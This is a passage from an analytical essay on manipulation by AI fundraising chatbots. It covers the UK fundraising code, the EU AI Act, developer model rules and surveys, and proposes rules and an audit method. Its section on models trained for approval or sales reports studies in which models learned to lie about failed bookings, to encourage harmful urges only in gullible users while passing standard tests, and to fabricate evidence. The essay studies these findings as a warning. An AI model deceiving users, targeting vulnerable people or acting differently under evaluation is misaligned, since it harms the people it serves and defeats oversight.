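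Companies already use machine learning to increase monthly giving. *AI optimization for recurring giving* (Farmakovskii and Badrutdinova, 2026) describes how Fundraise Up decides which visitors to its donation pages should see the monthly option first. Its model estimates how much seeing that option first would change what each visitor does. The company wants to prompt people who plan to give once but would switch to monthly giving, and to avoid pushing people who would leave. In a 26-day test with 600,000 visitors, the rate of recurring donations rose by 26.76% and average revenue per user by 4.12%, with no drop in one-time gifts.

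Visitors can see the monthly option, so many of the new monthly donors may have welcomed the suggestion. But someone like Ruth, who overlooked the setting, would also count as having switched. The test was too short to tell these donors apart, because it ended before any of their second monthly payments were due. The company's account includes no figures for refunds or cancellations.

### Models trained for approval or sales

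Several experiments have found that rewarding a language model for approval or sales can teach it to deceive people, although none involved donations. An early example, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), trained small models on ratings from simulated users. One model acted as a booking assistant whose bookings failed. Users couldn't see the error and gave poor ratings when the assistant mentioned it, so the model learned to tell them the booking had gone through.

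In another test, users discussed harmful urges, such as a temptation to take drugs. Only 2% of the users would reward the model for encouraging these urges, and their descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage these users while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original.

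The researchers also used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking assistant then stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of making them, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

Sales pitches resemble donation appeals because both ask the audience to part with money. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to write product pitches, using simulated customers' choices between pairs of pitches. After one kind of training, a Llama model beat its original version in 55.9% of comparisons, and the share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. One pitch described a watch case as silicone, though the product description did not mention silicone. Real people also preferred the trained model's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons.

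That is only about one more misleading pitch in every 300. Success and deception also didn't always rise together. A Qwen model misrepresented products more often after training but sold hardly any better. When El and Zou trained the Llama model to write popular social media posts, it produced less disinformation than it had before training.

A newer experiment, reported in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), found a much larger effect. It trained models to act as prosecutors, using records of historical London trials. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, and the reward depended on how much the model raised a simulated juror's belief that the defendant was guilty. When jurors began with a 10% belief in guilt, one model's average effect rose from 49 to 86 percentage points during training. The number of fabricated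 claims rose from about one per case to more than six.

Training against jurors who were hard to convince produced more fabrication than training against neutral ones. If fundraising works the same way, a chatbot would lie most to reluctant donors. Wei and colleagues compared 42 strategies and found that misrepresentation was among those most strongly associated with a change in the juror's belief. Logical argument, an honest strategy, was also associated with larger changes, but the reward did not favor it over misrepresentation.

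A charity that rewarded a chatbot only for donations would probably get more false claims too, since donors usually can't check what a chatbot tells them. The increase would probably not be the same size as in these experiments. The trained models were far smaller than the Claude model that out-raised professional canvassers, and simulated jurors may be easier to fool than people with money at stake. Nobody has trained a language model by trial and error on real donors and counted its false claims.

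### Manipulation that nobody intended

Noggle judges whether someone manipulates by what she is trying to do, and Susser and colleagues require an intention to hide the influence. If a program selects a message that nobody at the charity has read, there may be no such intention. Ruth still loses the same amount of money whether a designer ticked the box to catch her or a program kept it ticked because that raised more donations.

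One could look for intent in the system itself. Williams and colleagues had a trained model write private reasoning before it replied. In that reasoning, the model was often willing to deceive users, but almost always justified this as being for their own good. The researchers warn that written reasoning may not reflect what produced a reply. Even if it does, a model that had learned to see its harmful advice as helpful might not count as manipulative by Noggle's standard.

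The courtroom experiment shows a similar problem. Wei and colleagues asked their models whether claims the models had fabricated were true of the case. Models at later stages of training were worse at recognizing the same fabrications, and models did worse when asked mid-trial than when asked separately. If manipulation required knowing that a claim is false, training could make a model fabricate more while making each fabrication less likely to count as manipulation.

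A better substitute for intent is the reason the program kept a message. Biologists call some orchids deceptive because their flowers resemble female wasps, although orchids have no intentions. The resemblance spread because it fooled male wasps into pollinating the flowers. Similarly, a program may keep a message because the message misleads donors, even if no one planned that. In Susser and colleagues' example, by contrast, a designer leaves a box ticked by mistake, and the box would be ticked whether or not donors overlooked it.

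Researchers can test this explanation by correcting the message. Suppose the net charity's chatbot settles on a message saying that £10 pays for five nets, which raises £3.30 per person. If the message raises only £3.00 after someone corrects the number to two, the false number brought in the other 30 pence and is probably why the program kept the message. If the corrected message still raises £3.30, the number was an ordinary mistake. The charity should fix it either way, but only in the first case did the program select the message because it misled people. Under this test, unlike Klenk's proposal, a true sentence selected because it informed people doesn't count as manipulation.

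People are still responsible. A manager who pays fundraisers by results and never listens to their calls is careless, even if she doesn't want them to lie. The same is true of a charity that rewards a chatbot for donations and never reads its conversations. If its staff learn that a message works only because donors believe something false, and they keep using it, they are manipulating donors by Noggle's standard too.

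## Rules for AI systems that ask for money

A charity that adds a chatbot to its donation page has to decide what the chatbot may write, even though philosophers still disagree about what manipulation is. Regulators and AI developers have already set some rules, but most of these concern human fundraisers or AI in general, so they don't fully cover fundraising chatbots.

### The UK fundraising code

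Charities in the UK work under the Fundraising Regulator's *Code of Fundraising Practice* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. The Code isn't legally binding, but the regulator investigates complaints and usually publishes its findings when a charity has broken a rule.

Several rules resemble the criteria for manipulation. Fundraisers must not mislead donors, including by exaggerating or leaving out information, and they need evidence for any claim people are likely to take literally. They must not put "undue pressure" on anyone to give, and must end the conversation when asked. They must also not take advantage of a donor's mistake. The Fundraising Regulator's *Key behaviours expected of fundraisers* gives the example of a donor who writes £50 on a form when she meant £5. By the same reasoning, the net charity shouldn't keep Ruth's monthly payments once it has reason to think she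 overlooked the ticked box.

Other rules require case studies to represent real situations, and a charity must make clear if it has changed any details. It can't claim, as the letter about Rokia did, that a gift will help a particular child if the money may go elsewhere. Anything enclosed with a letter must not encourage people to give out of guilt or embarrassment, so a charity would have trouble defending unrequested cards sent to make Ella feel indebted.

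The Code also forbids fundraisers to encourage a donor to cancel or change an existing gift in favor of another charity. A chatbot that persuaded a hospice's monthly donors to buy nets instead would break this rule even if everything it wrote was true. The rule seems to protect charities from each other more than it protects donors from manipulation.

Some of the most precise rules apply only to phone calls. Callers must make clear that they are going to ask for money, and they can't ask more than three times in one call. For text chats, the charity has only the general rule about undue pressure. The Code also tells charities to consider whether the way they pay fundraisers fits their values. Rewarding a chatbot for donations can influence what it writes, much as pay can influence what a fundraiser says.

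In December 2025 the Fundraising Regulator added more specific advice in its *Guidance for using artificial intelligence in fundraising*, which holds a charity responsible for everything its AI produces. Someone should check AI-generated content before the charity uses it, and the charity should monitor chatbots, since nobody can check their messages in advance. The regulator also recommends testing AI tools on a small scale and publishing a policy on their use. How much a charity should tell donors about its use of AI depends on the risk of misleading them. The guidance doesn't discuss how a charity should score its messages, although the score can determine whether a system learns to mislead people.

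### The European ban on harmful manipulation

The EU's AI Act bans some forms of manipulation. *Prohibited practices*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists four conditions for the ban. If the net charity's chatbot told people in Germany that £10 pays for five nets, when it pays for two, the ban would apply only if all four conditions held.

The first condition is that someone markets, puts into service or uses an AI system. Using the chatbot meets this condition, but using an ordinary web form with a ticked box would not.

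The second condition is that the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, reads the European Commission's guidelines as requiring no human intent to deceive, although the word "purposefully" seems to require it. On that reading, the false number could meet this condition even if nobody at the charity chose it.

The third condition is that the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behavior. The false number would probably meet this condition if it led people to give when they otherwise would not have. Because the effect alone is enough, the Act can cover a message that a program selected and nobody read before it was sent.

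The ban's fourth condition is that the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. According to the law firm Freshfields, this includes financial harm. But BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI* describes the ban as covering AI designs that manipulate users into "substantial financial commitments", and £10 is not substantial for most people.

A hidden monthly charge is a stronger case. If an AI system signed Ruth up for £10 a month, she would lose £350 over three years on top of the £10 she meant to give. That may still not be significant harm if she earns £30,000 a year, but it could be for Maya, who is behind on her rent. A regulator might also add up the losses of 100,000 donors, but the *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* call for the bans to be interpreted narrowly. Most manipulative requests for small donations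 therefore probably fall outside this ban, though consumer and data protection law may cover them.

The guidelines also exempt "lawful persuasion". According to DLA Piper's summary, such persuasion can appeal to both reason and emotion but must explain the system's objectives and how it works. A chatbot instructed to hide its aim, like the one in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, would not qualify.

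A second ban covers systems that exploit people because of their age, disability, or social or economic situation. It might protect Maya because of her debts, but Walter's inability to leave a favor unreturned probably would not qualify him for protection.

Breaking either ban can cost a company €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Regulators have had little time to use this power. According to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the enforcement rules apply only from 2 August 2026.

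### What developers tell their models

AI developers also publish rules for their own models. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic allows the model to influence people with evidence, sound arguments, and accurate, relevant appeals to emotion or self-interest, but not with techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. Claude should also be suspicious of any influence it would not be comfortable disclosing or would expect the person to be upset to discover. These two tests resemble the hidden-influence and later-judgment criteria.

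A business that builds on Claude can't instruct it to manipulate users against their interests, for example by creating false urgency. The phrase "against their interests" is less clear for donations, since every donor gives up money for someone else's benefit.

OpenAI's Model Spec forbids a model from steering users toward an agenda of its own, including by psychological manipulation or by concealing relevant facts. This rule doesn't exactly fit a fundraising chatbot, which usually pursues the charity's agenda. OpenAI also prohibits using its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation, and that rule could cover a charity's chatbot.

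Neither document guarantees how a model will behave, so a charity still needs to read what its chatbot writes. In the donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, Claude may have appealed to regret despite instructions to stick to facts.

### What the public accepts

YouGov's *Bots for good* is a November 2026 survey of people in the UK about charities' use of AI. Civil Society's *Public mostly opposed to charities using AI for personalised appeals, survey finds* (2026) reports the results for 2,097 respondents.

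| Use of AI by a charity | Unacceptable | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional stories or images of the kinds of people it helps | 69% | 12% |
| Appeals personalized using a donor's past giving | 59% | 14% |
| Videos with AI-generated content | 58% | 16% |
| Stories based on real people's experiences, with someone checking them | 44% | 31% |

No use of AI covered by the survey was acceptable to a majority, not even summarizing research for staff, so some of the opposition may be to AI in general. Charities have long used past gifts to decide how much to suggest, and the survey doesn't show whether people would object less if a staff member did this instead of an AI system.

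Chappell and Koshy (2026) surveyed 1,020 American donors that September for *Donor Perceptions of AI*. Asked which uses of AI concerned them, 70% chose bots portrayed as humans and 36% chose support chatbots. Donors therefore seem more worried about bots posing as humans than about chatbots themselves. About 32% said they would be less likely to give to a charity that announced it was using AI. That figure had hardly changed since 2024, although the share of donors who were very familiar with AI had risen from 32% to 50%.

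People also object to pressure, whoever applies it. In a survey of 1,626 UK charity supporters, 34% had considered leaving a charity because its messages felt guilt-heavy or pushy (reported in Civil Society, *Third of charity supporters consider stopping due to pushy messages, research finds*, 2026).

These survey answers may not predict what people will give. Newman and Shen's participants wrongly predicted the effect of thank-you gifts, and experiments with openly AI-written appeals had mixed results. The surveys are better evidence of what people object to. That matters because a donor can dislike a method and still give, and the later-judgment criterion depends partly on whether she objects.

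### Five candidate rules

The existing rules allow a charity to use techniques that its donors would resent. The five rules below are stricter and easier to test.

| Rule | Experimental support | How to check | Likely cost in donations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Create no belief that the system knows to be false | People could hardly tell true claims from false ones (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Compare claims with the charity's records, and ask donors what they think their money does | Unknown; probably small for false matches, since announcing seed money also works |
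| 2. Use nothing that stops working once donors know about it | Visible defaults survived disclosure (Bruns and colleagues), but a chatbot told to hide its aim lost half its effect (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | Explain the technique to a random half of donors | Little for suggested amounts, more for hidden aims |
| 3. Make it easy to refuse | About half of the hospital's doorstep donors would have preferred no visit (DellaVigna and colleagues) | Count requests after a refusal and the steps needed to leave | The doorstep opt-out box cut the share who gave by 28% to 42%, mostly by reducing small gifts |
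| 4. Start no recurring charge that the donor didn't request | A ticked box raised the share of gifts that started a weekly series from 2.8% to 10.1% (Posner and colleagues) | Ask new monthly donors a week later what they signed up for | The weekly box brought in 10.6% of the campaigns' later receipts |
| 5. Include later endorsement in the score | A thank-you email kept more pledgers from backing out, but also raised a measure of pressure and regret (Andreoni and Serra-Garcia) | Tell a random sample of donors how the request worked, then offer refunds | Depends on how heavily the score counts regret |

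The word "knows" in the first rule gives a charity a reason to prefer a system that can't recognize its own fabrications. A charity can avoid this by giving the chatbot a list of approved facts and treating any other claim about the charity's work as a breach. The chatbot would then have to admit that it can't answer some reasonable questions. The list also wouldn't prevent misleading omissions, such as describing only the village where malaria fell by half, so the charity should check what donors believe as well as what the chatbot wrote.

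The second rule may forbid honest requests, such as a true appeal that raises less money once readers learn that AI wrote it. Donors who learn that a charity tests its wording may also doubt true statements. The charity should therefore explain only the technique it is testing, and treat a large drop in donations as a reason to investigate rather than proof of manipulation.

Small charities may not have enough visitors to run this test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each version of the page needs roughly

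n = 16p(1 − p)/d²

visitors, where p is the average share who give and d is the difference between the versions. To detect the loss of half the guilt line's effect in the invented example, from 25% of visitors giving to 22.5%, the charity would need about 4,600 visitors for each version. Several charities could share the results of one test.

One objection to the third rule is that some people hesitate and are later glad that the fundraiser asked again. The Code presumably allows three requests in a phone call for this reason. A chatbot can answer a question such as "How much goes on salaries?" and then ask again, because the question wasn't a refusal, but it should stop after a clear "no". An easy refusal also has to be free of insults, because a button marked "No, I don't care about children" makes refusing unpleasant even though it takes only one click.

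The fourth rule is the easiest to defend. Monthly gifts help a charity plan, but it can still get them from donors like Priya, who don't mind leaving a box ticked, by asking "Once or monthly?" with neither option selected. Making the choice this clear is harder in a conversation, where a donor may type "sounds good" after a long message that mentions monthly giving in passing. The chatbot should then tell her the amount, how often she will pay and how to cancel, and ask her to confirm.

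The fifth rule requires the charity to decide how bad it is for a donor to regret giving. In the invented example, 4 donors who saw the plain page and 15 who saw the guilt line accepted refunds. Suppose that all 4 from the plain page and 4 of the 15 from the guilt line had given £20 each, and the other 11 had given £5 each.

| | Plain page | Guilt line |
|---|---|---|
| Raised from 1,000 visitors | £4,000 | £4,250 |
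| Refunds | −£80 | −£135 |
| Left after refunds | £3,920 | £4,115 |

The guilt line is still ahead by £195. To reverse that, the score would have to deduct about £18 for each of the 11 extra people who regretted giving, on top of their refunds. The size of that penalty is a moral judgment that can't be derived from the data, and the charity's trustees should make it before they see which message is ahead.

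The charity would also need to write these refunds into its policy, because the Fundraising Regulator generally allows refunds only under a charity's policies or in exceptional circumstances.

### Auditing one conversation

Suppose Owen, who gave the net charity £20 last year, opens its chat window to ask what his donation achieved. The table lists the chatbot's messages and shows whether each one follows the five rules.

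| Chatbot's message | Verdict |
|---|---|
| "I'm the charity's AI assistant. I can answer questions, and I'll also ask you for a donation." | Acceptable. Owen knows what he is talking to and what it is for. |
| "Your £20 paid for four nets." | Acceptable if the charity's records support it. |
| "If you give tonight, a supporter will double your gift." | Breaks rule 1. The supporter will give the same amount whatever Owen does, tonight or later. |
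| "How will you feel tomorrow if you do nothing?" | The criteria disagree. |
| After Owen writes that money is tight and he would rather not: "Surely you can manage £2?" | Breaks rule 3. Owen has refused, and the message makes it embarrassing to refuse again. |
| After Owen gives £2: "Thank you! I've made it monthly so you don't have to remember." | Breaks rule 4. Owen can see the charge, but he didn't ask for it. |

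The question about tomorrow counts as manipulation under the pressure criterion because it makes refusing less pleasant. It would also exploit a weakness if the system chose it because Owen's records suggested that he gives when he feels guilty. But it doesn't state anything false, its purpose is obvious, and it doesn't bypass reason in the strict sense, since Owen has to think about his answer. Nobody knows whether he would later object to it.

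Owen hasn't refused yet, so the third rule doesn't exclude the question. The second and fifth rules might, but only after the charity has tested the question on other donors. Until then, the charity should leave the question out and use facts about impact, which had a similar effect in the petition experiment by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues.

A line-by-line audit can miss a technique that depends on the order of the messages. "Do you think every child should have a net?" is harmless by itself, but saying yes could be the first of several small commitments that make a later refusal embarrassing. The auditor therefore has to read whole conversations, but can read a random sample of them. If 1% of conversations contain a breach, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The charity should also read extra conversations with reluctant donors, since Wei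 and colleagues' results suggest that a chatbot may lie most to them.

### Who should answer for a breach

In the UK, a charity is responsible for what its chatbot writes. In *Putting public trust at the heart of AI in fundraising*, Winyard, the Fundraising Regulator's director of policy, warns that a charity can't assume someone else is responsible just because a supplier provides or operates the tool. Holding the charity responsible is convenient for donors, who know which charity they gave to but have probably never heard of its software supplier.

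Small charities carry a heavy burden because they may have no way to find out what a supplier's system has learned. The regulator has rules for online fundraising platforms, but UK Fundraising's *Regulator tells AI advisers and suppliers to reflect its guidance too* notes that it doesn't regulate AI advisers and has set out no formal way to make them comply.

The EU divides responsibility between the companies that provide AI systems and the organizations that use them. The European Commission expects each to take the measures it is best placed to take. For a general-purpose chatbot, the developer should build in safeguards against harmful manipulation, and the organization using it must not bypass them.

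Under this principle, responsibility for a breach in a donation request depends on how the breach happened. If the net charity wrongly claims in its own fact sheet that £10 pays for five nets, the charity is at fault. If the fact sheet is right but the model invents the number, the developer shares the blame, and so does the charity if it goes months without reading the conversations. If a platform rewards one system for donations to hundreds of charities and the system learns to hide monthly charges, the platform is mainly responsible, because it chose the reward and can see a pattern across charities that no single charity can. The platform may also profit from the charges if it takes a percentage of each gift.

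If responsibility is divided, each organization may blame the others while Ruth waits for her money. She should be able to get a refund from the charity, which can then recover the cost from its supplier. For that to work, the charity's contract has to give it the right to see the conversations, know what the system is rewarded for and switch the system off. A small charity has little power to demand these terms from a large platform, so regulators would have to require platforms to offer them.
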